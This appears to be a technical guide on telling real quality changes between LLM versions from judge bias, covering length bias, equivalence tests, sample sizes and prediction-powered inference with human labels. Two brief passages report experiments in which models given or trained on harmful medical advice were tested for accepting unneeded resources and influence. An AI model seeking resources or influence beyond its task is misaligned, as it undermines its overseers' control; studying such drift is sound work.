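Once a team has the judge's scores and the judge-free metrics for both versions, it can sort the result into one of four patterns. A signal counts as having moved if it changed by more than the usual difference between two runs of the same version. The table assumes that any change in the judge's score was a rise.

| What moved | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation | Test that separates them |
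|---|---|---|---|
| Only the judge | The new version gets more facts right in the same style | The judge changed, or it rewards something the metrics don't count | Re-score the old answers today, then check facts in the answers whose scores rose most |
| Only the metrics | The style changed and the content didn't | The content changed too, but the judge missed it or had no room on its scale | Run checks with known answers, count top scores, test the judge's sensitivity |
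| Both | The answers are longer because they contain more of use | The judge rewards length itself | Score the same content at two lengths |
| Neither | The versions behave alike | The sample is too small, gains and losses cancel, or neither signal measures what changed | Run an equivalence test, count changed results, try other settings |

Answers can become more accurate without any change in the metrics. A new system prompt that adds headings to every answer can change the metrics a lot without affecting quality. Even two signals that rise together may not confirm each other. For example, a word count and the scores from a judge that scores long answers higher both depend on length.

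### When only one signal moves

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) measured what two small models lose when they run with less precise weights. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their answers to 220 prompts from 1 to 7. A judge-free metric compared the compressed model's probabilities for each next token with the original's, where 1 means identical. At 3-bit precision, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on this metric for English prose and lost 0.46 rating points. Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher for code, at 0.86, but lost 3.11 points. Across individual answers, the metric's rank correlation with the change in rating was only 0.19 for Qwen and 0.25 for Llama.

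The metric does badly because it treats all tokens alike. In an earlier experiment on the same Qwen model, replacing a digit with a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome 23.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% for a punctuation mark. The judge was more reliable here. On hard problems with checkable answers, it gave Qwen's correct answers an average score of 6.07 and its wrong answers 2.45. In both models' runs, no answer that failed the check scored a 6 or a 7.

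*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment with the reverse pattern. The experiment put 100 exchanges with harmful medical advice into Qwen3.5-9B's prompt, as if the model had given the advice itself. An LLM classifier then labelled the model's answers to test questions, such as whether it would decline resources that it didn't need. The share of good answers was within one percentage point of the share after 100 exchanges with correct advice. But the model ran out of tokens without answering on 55 of 790 attempts, compared with none after the correct advice. The classifier covered only finished answers, so the share of good answers left out the attempts in which the behaviour had most clearly changed.

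Judge scores may also stay the same because many are already at the maximum. In the compression experiment, the original Qwen model received a 7 on 68% of prompts, so no improvement could have raised those scores.

A judge that correctly calls identical answers a tie may still miss real differences. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges 102 pairs of identical answers and 102 pairs in which one answer was better. Qwen2.5-32B called a tie on every identical pair with both a strict and a neutral prompt. In the other pairs, it picked the better answer only 58.8% of the time with the strict prompt, compared with 82.4% with the neutral one. An unchanged judge score is therefore good evidence of unchanged quality only if the judge has passed a sensitivity test.

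### Splitting a rise of half a point

Suppose a team runs 400 prompts through the old and new versions of its assistant. The judge's average score rises from 7.10 to 7.60, and the median length rises from 180 to 265 words. The new version might be more thorough, or the judge might be giving answers higher scores just because they are longer.

The team has today's judge re-score the stored old answers. It also has a model condense the new answers to about the old length, keeping every claim, and scores those too:

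| Answers | Scored | Average | Step | Source of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | at the time | 7.10 | | |
| Old | today | 7.40 | +0.30 | the judge |
| New, condensed | today | 7.45 | +0.05 | left over |
| New | today | 7.60 | +0.15 | elaboration |

So 60% of the rise came from the judge. Neither of the team's initial explanations accounts for it, even though the answers did get longer.

Each step compares two scores per prompt on the same 400 prompts. If these paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error is 1.2/√400 = 0.06, and a 95% interval is about ±0.12. The judge's shift is clear (0.18 to 0.42). The effect of elaboration is probably real, but its size is uncertain (0.03 to 0.27). The remaining 0.05 could easily be zero (−0.07 to 0.17).

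The last two steps both depend on the score for the condensed answers. If that score is 0.05 too low by chance, the elaboration step comes out 0.05 too large and the leftover step 0.05 too small. These errors cancel in the sum of the two steps, 0.20, so the team should report 0.20 instead of 0.50 as the difference between the versions under today's judge.

Part of the 0.15 may reflect a real difference in quality rather than bias. Condensing may have removed an example or a warning that some users need, and the judge would then be right to score the shorter answer lower. Even if condensing keeps every claim, a worked explanation can be easier to follow than a dense one. The model that condensed the answers may also have made their wording clumsier.

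Checking the condensed answers for lost content narrows this down. Suppose 100 of them lack a useful point from the original and score 0.36 lower on average, while the other 300 keep everything and score 0.08 lower. The overall average is (100 × 0.36 + 300 × 0.08)/400 = 0.15, as before. But only the 0.08 comes from answers with the same content, and even that may include some credit for readability. To test whether rewriting itself has an effect, the team can have the same model reword the old answers without changing their length. A full paired rendering design, with both lengths written to the same list of claims, avoids most of these problems.

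Using the same judge for both versions doesn't remove length bias. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison if they stay the same. That is true of general strictness, but not of a preference for length when one version writes 85 words more than the other.

### When effort and incentives change the text

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) produced two of the four patterns on the same writing tasks. The study tested whether models write better when good work would lead to an outcome they prefer. Zhou and Ackerman first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people in different countries, and used the choices to calculate each model's ranking of the outcomes.

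The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. The prompts came in pairs, with one naming an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other naming one from the bottom third. Three LLM judges compared the texts in both orders without seeing the promised outcome.

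In a separate comparison, both prompts promised the same outcome, and one of them also urged the model to make its best effort:

| | Urged to make an effort | Offered a preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, ties excluded | 76.8% | 51.2% |
| 95% interval | 71.8% to 81.8% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Extra words, essays | 17.0 | 0.3 |
| Extra words, grant abstracts | 14.4 | 4.7 |
| Extra words, incident reports | 66.4 | 1.6 |

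The effort instruction moved both signals and, in three of the four tasks, made the models use more rare words. The preferred outcomes moved neither signal, and Zhou and Ackerman report that no text feature differed after correction for multiple comparisons. The increase of 4.7 words in grant abstracts came close to significance. Its interval, 1.8 to 7.5, implies a p-value of about 0.001, which would survive a Bonferroni correction for the 16 features in the published table, so the researchers presumably corrected for more comparisons. The increase is still very small, at 0.07 standard deviations.

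The effort comparison is a positive control, a change that the measurements ought to detect. It shows that the judges and the text features can both register a difference on these tasks. Without it, a win rate of 51.2% might only mean that the judges can't tell two grant abstracts apart.

The 76.8% figure is weaker evidence that effort improved quality, because the judges may have rewarded length. Longer texts also tended to win in the comparison of promised outcomes, where the outcome hardly affected length. Zhou and Ackerman also found gains in qualities such as argument depth, but another LLM rated those and may share the judges' preferences.

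The translations are more convincing evidence because the source text largely fixes their length. Any length difference was too small for the researchers to list, and translations written under the effort instruction still won 61.8% of the time. That suggests a real improvement, but a smaller one than the 76.8% figure implies.

### The 2023 reports that GPT-4 was getting worse

Automatic scores can raise false alarms without any LLM judge. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, and the results were widely read as proof that the model had deteriorated:

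| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass as written | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that pass after removal of non-code text | 52% | 70% |
| Correct labels, 500 prime numbers | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Correct labels, 500 primes and 500 composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Characters per answer on the 1,000 numbers | 638.3 | 3.9 |

The programs were solutions to 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that tests programming exercises automatically. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version wrapped its code in Markdown backticks, which made the text invalid as a program. With the backticks and other extra text removed, the June version solved 35 problems and the older version solved 26, though this difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.06 if the two runs count as separate samples).

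It was a mistake to read the 10% pass rate as a measure of programming ability, but it did accurately measure how often the output would run unedited. A product that sent GPT-4's replies straight to a Python interpreter would have broken in June.

The code that extracts an answer can have an effect just as large. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) changed only the rule for finding the final answer in one model's saved solutions to grade-school math problems, and the reported accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

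The result on prime numbers had a different problem. The first version of the paper tested only primes, so "yes" was always the right answer. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported the drop in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Most of the apparent collapse was therefore a change in the default guess. They also pointed out that the paper had not checked whether the code was correct once formatting was set aside.

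The later version of the paper includes the cleaned-up code and 500 composite numbers. Accuracy on the mixed set still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, which seems to conflict with the critics' claim that both versions of the model were equally bad. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were even or divisible by five. The March model could apparently recognise some of those easy cases, while the June model labelled nearly everything composite. Performance therefore did decline, but by much less than the headline suggested.

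The fall in answer length from 638 characters to 4 is a clue to the cause, because the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and the June version had stopped writing any. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the lost steps mattered much, because the March version usually listed the possible divisors without trying them. They distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, which later training can change without removing the capability. A change in behaviour can harm a team that depends on the model as much as a loss of capability can, but a new prompt may be enough to fix the behaviour.

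### Comparing changes in points and words

A rise of 0.20 points and a rise of 85 words are hard to compare because they are in different units. A standardised effect makes them comparable by dividing each change by the standard deviation of single answers. Suppose that in the worked example the mean length also rose by 85 words, and that single answers have a standard deviation of 1.6 points in score and 120 words in length. The standardised effects are then 0.20/1.6 = 0.13 for score and 85/120 = 0.71 for length. Relative to the usual spread between answers, length changed far more than rated quality.

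Standardising also helps when comparing tasks. In Zhou and Ackerman's effort comparison, the 17.0 extra words in essays equalled 0.46 standard deviations, while the 14.4 extra words in grant abstracts equalled only 0.25, because the abstracts varied more in length.

These effect sizes depend on the choice of standard deviation. Dividing 0.20 by the standard deviation of the paired differences, 1.2, gives 0.17 instead of 0.13, so a report should state which one it used. If a judge gives almost every answer the same score, its standard deviation is very small and can make a trivial change look large, so it is best to report the raw change as well.

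### Showing that nothing changed

To claim that quality is unchanged, a team needs an equivalence test, with a margin set at the largest difference it is willing to ignore. The usual method for average scores is two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether the difference is above the negative margin, and the other tests whether it is below the positive margin. Both are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margins.

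In the worked example, the difference between the old answers and the condensed new ones was 0.05, with a 90% interval of −0.05 to 0.15. This shows equivalence within 0.2 points but not within 0.1. Kaplan reports the smallest margin that would have shown equivalence, here about 0.15, so that readers can apply their own standard.

The margin should come from what matters to users, and the team has to set it before seeing the results. Recent papers have justified theirs in different ways:

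- Kaplan used 0.3 points on the seven-point scale in the compression study, which was smaller than any effect the judge had flagged as noticeable in pilot runs.
- *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores.
- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points, because the gap between its two groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and repeated the test at 3 and 7.
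- *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used 10 percentage points to match the width of its difficulty bands. Four models had statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points between the languages, but all four passed the equivalence test.

Such margins are rare. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance.

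An interval can also support a limited claim when a study ran no equivalence test. The win rate for preferred outcomes was 51.2%, with a 90% interval of roughly 49.1% to 53.3%, so the overall effect is within 4 points of an even split, though not certainly within 3. For grant abstracts alone, the 95% interval is 49.5% to 58.3%, so an effect of 8 points is still possible. The win rates exclude ties, which made up more than half of all comparisons.

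Zhang and Yang report a null result in the same way. They gave the old and new versions of a judge the same background facts to see whether this would close the gap between their scores. The gap narrowed by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and the test ruled out an effect of 0.143 or more. They could therefore conclude that missing facts explain at most a small part of the gap, but not that missing facts explain none of it.

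### How many prompts it takes

Power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size. With 80% power and a test at the 5% level, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). In the worked example, this is 2.8 × 0.06 = 0.17 points, so the team could easily have missed a real improvement of 0.05. For equivalence tests, the multiplier is 2.93 (1.645 + 1.28), assuming that the true difference is zero. The table applies both multipliers to paired differences with a standard deviation of 1.2:

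| Size of difference or margin | Prompts to detect the difference | Prompts to show equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 130 | 140 |
| 0.2 | 280 | 310 |
| 0.1 | 1,130 | 1,230 |
| 0.05 | 4,520 | 4,930 |

Detecting a difference half as large, or showing equivalence within a margin half as wide, takes four times as many prompts. Showing equivalence also takes more prompts if the versions differ slightly, because the estimate then tends to be closer to one of the margins.

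Singh provides a similar table for benchmark accuracy, but its sample sizes are too low. The formula uses a multiplier of 2.49, which would give 80% power if only one of the two tests had to succeed. Since both have to, the power is 60%. The correct sizes are about 39% larger. For two compressed versions of one model that disagreed on 17.7% of items, showing equivalence within 2 percentage points would take about 3,780 items instead of the published 2,730.

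Detecting changes in rare behaviours takes especially large samples. Kaplan calculates that telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version. A team with 400 prompts therefore can't say much about changes in a behaviour this rare.

Versions of the same question don't count as independent questions, because their answers are correlated. Kaplan used six paraphrases of most questions, and this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If the variance tripled in the worked example, the standard error would be 0.10 instead of 0.06, and the effect of elaboration would no longer be significant. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for both pairing and related questions. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates these standard errors, as well as sample sizes and corrections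 for multiple comparisons.

Adding more prompts would help more than making the judge more consistent. In the compression study, Kaplan attributes 8% to 12% of the variance in the paired scores to the judge's inconsistency. This estimate seems to count the noise in only one rating and leave out the two reference ratings that each paired score also includes, but the share stays below a fifth even when they are counted. Most of the noise comes from the judged model. For example, the unmodified Qwen model solved 19 of 27 mathematics problems on one run and 15 on the next.

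Running the same version twice is also a good test of the whole procedure. The expected difference is zero however biased the judge is, so a clear difference suggests a mistake in the set-up. In Kaplan's study, the measured difference was −0.05, with an interval of −0.18 to 0.08.

### Changes that an average hides

Two versions of a model can have the same average score and still give different answers. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of them, but got different items right in 128 of those. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on US medical licensing questions fell by only 0.8 points between March and June 2023, but 27.9% of its answers changed.

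Some answers change by chance. On a survey of opinions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the March and June versions, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. A team should report the share of prompts on which the result changed between versions, along with the share that changed between two runs of one version. If the average is stable and the two shares are similar, the claim that nothing changed is much stronger.

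Even then, the claim applies only to the settings used in the test. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was 75% harmful, then asked it questions about acquiring resources and influence. With step-by-step reasoning on, its rate of acceptable answers was within 3 percentage points of the rate for a model trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it was 30 points lower. If a team tests its assistant with reasoning on, then turns reasoning off to save money, it hasn't tested the version its users will get.

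### The order of checks

For a set of 400 prompts, the checks below are ordered from least to most effort. The team can stop as soon as one explains the change.

1. Inspect the saved files. Confirm that both versions received the same prompts and settings, and count empty, cut-off and unreadable answers. Run the same extraction code on both sets.

2. Calculate the judge-free metrics and the paired intervals for both signals. Find the share of answers with the top score and the share of prompts on which the result changed. This takes no model calls.

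3. Run any automatic tests of correctness, such as unit tests or comparisons with known answers, both on the raw output and after removing extra formatting.

4. Re-score the old answers with the current judge, which takes 400 calls. If their average rises as much as the reported improvement, the new version probably isn't the cause.

5. Measure the noise by generating and scoring a second set of answers from one version. This takes 400 calls to the assistant and 400 to the judge.

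6. If length or formatting changed, score the new answers without their Markdown symbols and in condensed form. This takes about 400 rewrites and 800 judge calls, plus some time to check a sample of the rewrites for lost content.

7. If the judge stayed still while the metrics moved, test its sensitivity to the kinds of mistake that matter most. People have to check the edited answers, so this usually costs more than all the earlier steps together.

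8. Have people compare the old and new answers to the prompts on which the remaining explanations predict different winners.

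## Settling a disagreement with human labels

If the cheaper checks can't rule out either of two explanations, the team needs people to label some of the answers. These labels are expensive, so the team has to choose carefully which answers to label, then combine the labels with the judge's scores for the rest. Human-labelled anchors like those in Li's drift monitor can't replace these new labels, because the anchors don't include the new version's answers.

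### Choosing which answers to label

The most useful prompts for diagnosis are those where the judge and the metrics conflict. Suppose that on 80 of 400 prompts, the judge prefers the new version's answer but the metrics suggest padding. The team can afford 100 human comparisons and splits them like this:

| Group | Prompts | Labelled | Sampling probability | Weight | People prefer the new answer |
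|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 24 |
| Other | 320 | 40 | 0.125 | 8 | 24 |

People chose the new answer in 48 of the 100 comparisons, but conflicts are overrepresented in this figure because the team labelled them six times as often as other prompts. Weighting each label by the inverse of its sampling probability corrects this and raises the new version's win rate from 48% to (24 × 1.33 + 24 × 8) / 400, or 56%. The team has to record the probabilities when it draws the sample, and it should choose prompts at random within each group.

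The random sample of other prompts is the only way to find cases where the judge and the metrics agree but are both wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that platforms that choose each comparison based on earlier votes must continue some random sampling as long as the judge is imperfect.

Heavy oversampling makes the overall result less precise. The 56% estimate has a standard error of about 6.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for a simple random sample of 100 prompts. But the team gets 60 labels on conflicts instead of about 20, and learns that people agree with the judge on only 40% of those conflicts.

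A set with many conflicts is also harder than ordinary data. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) oversampled texts on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with existing annotations, had people relabel them, and later tested Claude on the result. The paper warns readers to keep this sampling in mind when interpreting Claude's scores.

### Collecting the labels

Raters shouldn't know which version wrote an answer, how the judge scored it or why the team selected it. A program should shuffle the prompts, show the two answers in random order and remove phrases that reveal a model's name.

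Rating many answers once gives a more precise average than rating fewer answers several times. Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5 points for quality across answers and 1 point for rater noise. A budget of 300 ratings then gives a standard error of 0.10 if each rating goes to a different answer, and 0.16 if 100 answers are rated three times each. Repeated ratings are more useful for measuring the judge's error rate, because even a perfect judge will seem to be wrong 10% of the time if raters mislabel 10% of answers.

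### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Suppose the judge and the raters mark each answer as a pass or a fail. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the judge's pass rate p with a formula originally developed for screening tests:

true pass rate = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity here is the share of good answers that the judge passes, which is different from its sensitivity to edits. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a share t of the answers is good, the judge's pass rate is sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t). Solving for t gives the formula.

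| | Old version | New version, same error rates | New version, lower specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 70% | 78% | 78% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Specificity | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Corrected pass rate | 66.7% | 80% | 70% |

If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, the correction widens the gap from 8 points to 13.3. But the new version's answers are longer, and the judge may miss more of the errors in them. If the judge's specificity falls to 0.5 on those answers, the corrected gap is 3.3 points. The team therefore has to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each version.

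Estimating the judge's specificity takes many labels, because only bad answers count towards it. A random sample of 100 answers from the new version would include about 30 bad ones, so an estimated specificity of 0.5 would have a standard error of 0.09. Labelling a larger share of the answers that the judge failed would find bad answers faster, but it would make the judge look stricter than it is unless the team weights the labels.

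In one example by Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge's pass rate in that example is 30%, which corresponds to a true pass rate of zero, so the interval is cut off at zero. At a pass rate of 70%, the same formula gives about 540 labels for that width, even with unlimited judge scores.

The corrected pass rate can also be less precise than the average of the human labels alone. With 400 judged answers and 200 random labels, the old version's corrected pass rate has a standard error of 5.7 points, compared with 3.3 for the average of the 200 human labels. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena votes, where none of the seven judges they examined, including Claude Opus 4.6, would have improved on the human labels alone. By their formula, a judge that is equally good at recognising good and bad answers has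 to be right at least 85% of the time to help. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, so whether a judge helps depends on the task.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the labels to estimate the judge's average error directly:

estimate = judge's mean on all items + mean of (human score − judge's score) on labelled items

The method works for any numerical score. In the earlier worked example, today's judge scored the new version 0.20 points higher than the old one across 400 prompts. Suppose people rate both answers to 100 randomly chosen prompts on the same scale. On these prompts, the new version's average lead is 0.22 points according to the judge and 0.10 according to people. The estimated difference is 0.20 + (0.10 − 0.22) = 0.08 points.

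If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 for both the judge and the raters, and the gap between judge and raters has a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error is about 0.105, compared with 0.12 using the human ratings alone. The 95% interval is −0.13 to 0.29, so 100 labels aren't enough to tell whether the new version is better.

A bad judge can make the estimate worse than one from the human labels alone. In *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), people labelled about 10% of the items, and a Qwen2.5-7B judge scored the rest. Adding the judge's raw output to the labels increased the effective sample size by 2% on one task and reduced it by 40% on a coding task.

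A refined version, PPI++, reduces this risk by adjusting how much the judge counts:

estimate = human mean on labelled items + λ × (judge's mean on unlabelled items − judge's mean on labelled items)

With λ = 0, the judge has no influence. The best λ is higher when the judge follows human scores more closely. With enough data, using the best λ gives an estimate at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for pass-or-fail labels, even the basic prediction-powered estimate is more precise than the error-rate correction in large samples.

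Prediction-powered inference needs labelled answers that represent the answers being evaluated. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 75% of the labelled answers are good. The judge also passes 75% of them, so its average error on the labelled answers is zero. If only 50% of the new answers are good, the judge passes 60% of them, and the method leaves that figure uncorrected. The error-rate formula would give the correct figure of 50%, provided the judge's error rates stayed the same.

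If prompts have different sampling probabilities, the team divides each human-minus-judge difference by its prompt's probability, adds up the results and divides by the total number of prompts. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) develops this approach and compares it with uniform sampling. The ideal probability for a prompt is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it. If the judge is wrong on 40% of conflicts and 10% of other prompts, the team should label conflicts twice as often. Compared with uniform sampling, that reduces the variance of the correction by only 10%, while labelling conflicts six times as often increases the variance by 17%.

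Real gains from oversampling can be even smaller, because no one knows the error rates in advance. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, reran an experiment on survey data with the original code. Uniform sampling gave slightly narrower intervals than a half-and-half mixture of uniform and uncertainty-based sampling, and results on three other datasets were similar. Uniform sampling is therefore a good default for estimating an overall difference, and oversampling is mainly useful for finding out why the judge and the metrics disagree.

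### Comparing the methods on known answers

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested these methods on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's, in percentage points:

| Subject and judge | True difference | Judge alone | Shared error rates | Separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
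| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

When the correction used shared error rates, it made every comparison less accurate than the judge's uncorrected figures. Gemma was better at biology, but both judges favoured Qwen, and the correction widened Qwen's lead from about 12 points to 22 or 33. The 95% intervals excluded zero, so the wrong result appeared statistically significant.

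The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's biology answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In maths, the gap between the two models on this measure was small enough to be chance, but correcting both models with the same error rates still showed a clear lead for Qwen where there was almost no difference. Finding no significant difference in error rates therefore isn't enough to justify using the same rates for both models.

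Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but one interval for biology was very wide, from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ did best overall, although it overestimated Gemma's lead in biology. Three of its four intervals for biology lay entirely above the true difference, including two from runs with twice as many labels. The runs probably shared many of the labelled questions, so one unlucky sample may explain all three misses.

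### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate the largest possible benefit of adding a judge to a random sample of pass-or-fail labels:

largest possible saving factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the trusted labels on single answers. Combining 100 trusted labels with the judge's verdicts gives an estimate at most as precise as one from 173 trusted labels alone if r = 0.65, or 526 if r = 0.9.

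Dorner and colleagues prove that the factor can't exceed 2 if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the judged model's answers. In their main experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, it exceeded 2 only when flagship models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Larger savings are possible when judging an answer is much easier than writing one. Sargent and colleagues report cost reductions of up to 53% in simulations, but those came from choosing cheaper model comparisons.

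A judge that often agrees with people may not reduce the number of human labels you need. If 95% of answers are good, a judge that passes a random 95% of them agrees with the true labels 90.5% of the time, but it saves no labels because its verdicts are uncorrelated with the true ones (r = 0).

### Limits of human labels

These methods treat the human label as the truth, but people disagree. In *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), three annotators graded each of 1,200 answers to questions chosen or written to have clear solutions. Even with reference answers, they agreed unanimously that an answer was correct or incorrect in only 54% of cases. The study excluded another 14% because there was no consensus or the consensus was "not sure". Excluding ambiguous cases makes any judge look more accurate than it would be in use.

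Some disagreement reflects real differences in what people want. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that variation among human labels isn't necessarily noise that more labels would remove. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that groups of annotators can disagree widely on individual items, and that a leaderboard with few models can hide these disagreements. Raters should therefore resemble the product's users, and a report should include how the votes split.

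A judge may also seem to agree with people better than they agree with each other. This happened in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), probably because the judge was compared with the average of three people's ratings, while people were compared with each other's single ratings. If single ratings correlate at 0.4 with each other, a judge that knew the true quality would correlate at 0.82 with the average of three raters but only 0.63 with one of them. For a fair comparison, the team should compare each rater with the average of the other raters, and compare the judge with that same average.

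Human raters can share a judge's preference for length and formatting, as the votes on the French comparison site suggested. If raters and the judge both overvalue padding, the human-minus-judge difference will be close to zero and prediction-powered inference will leave the bias in place. Asking raters to mark errors and missing points before they choose a winner should help. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply equally to biased crowdworkers, so a team can treat cheap human labels like a judge's scores and correct them with a smaller set of expert labels.

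Expert labels are hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to evaluate models on executive decisions, warns that another panel would give different numbers. Newer models are also harder to add once the original experts are unavailable.

### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick and colleagues also tested when judges can replace experts. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Judges then had to pick the correct answer from pairs in which one was right and one was wrong. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa:

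| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The other four judges followed the same pattern. Without a reference, the five judges' kappas on questions they had answered wrongly ranged from −0.08 to 0.39. With human-written references, they ranged from 0.56 to 0.92. These questions may have been harder to grade in general, but that can't fully explain the low kappas, because a correct reference largely fixed the judges' grading on the same questions. All five judges are old, and newer ones would answer more of the questions correctly, but the result is still a reason to distrust a judge on questions it can't answer correctly.

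The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had verified. It was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with one that people had edited to be wrong. Unchecked references are risky, since 15 of the 40 that GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or had invalid reasoning. Krumdick and colleagues also found that using a judge's own answers as references increased its self-preference, so a different model should draft the references.

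A human label applies to one answer, while a checked reference answer helps the judge grade every version's answer to the same question. For factual tasks, the team may therefore get more from its experts by having them check references before they label answers. Adding references changes the judge's errors, so the team has to rerun the judge on all the answers and recalculate the correction. It can reuse the human labels.
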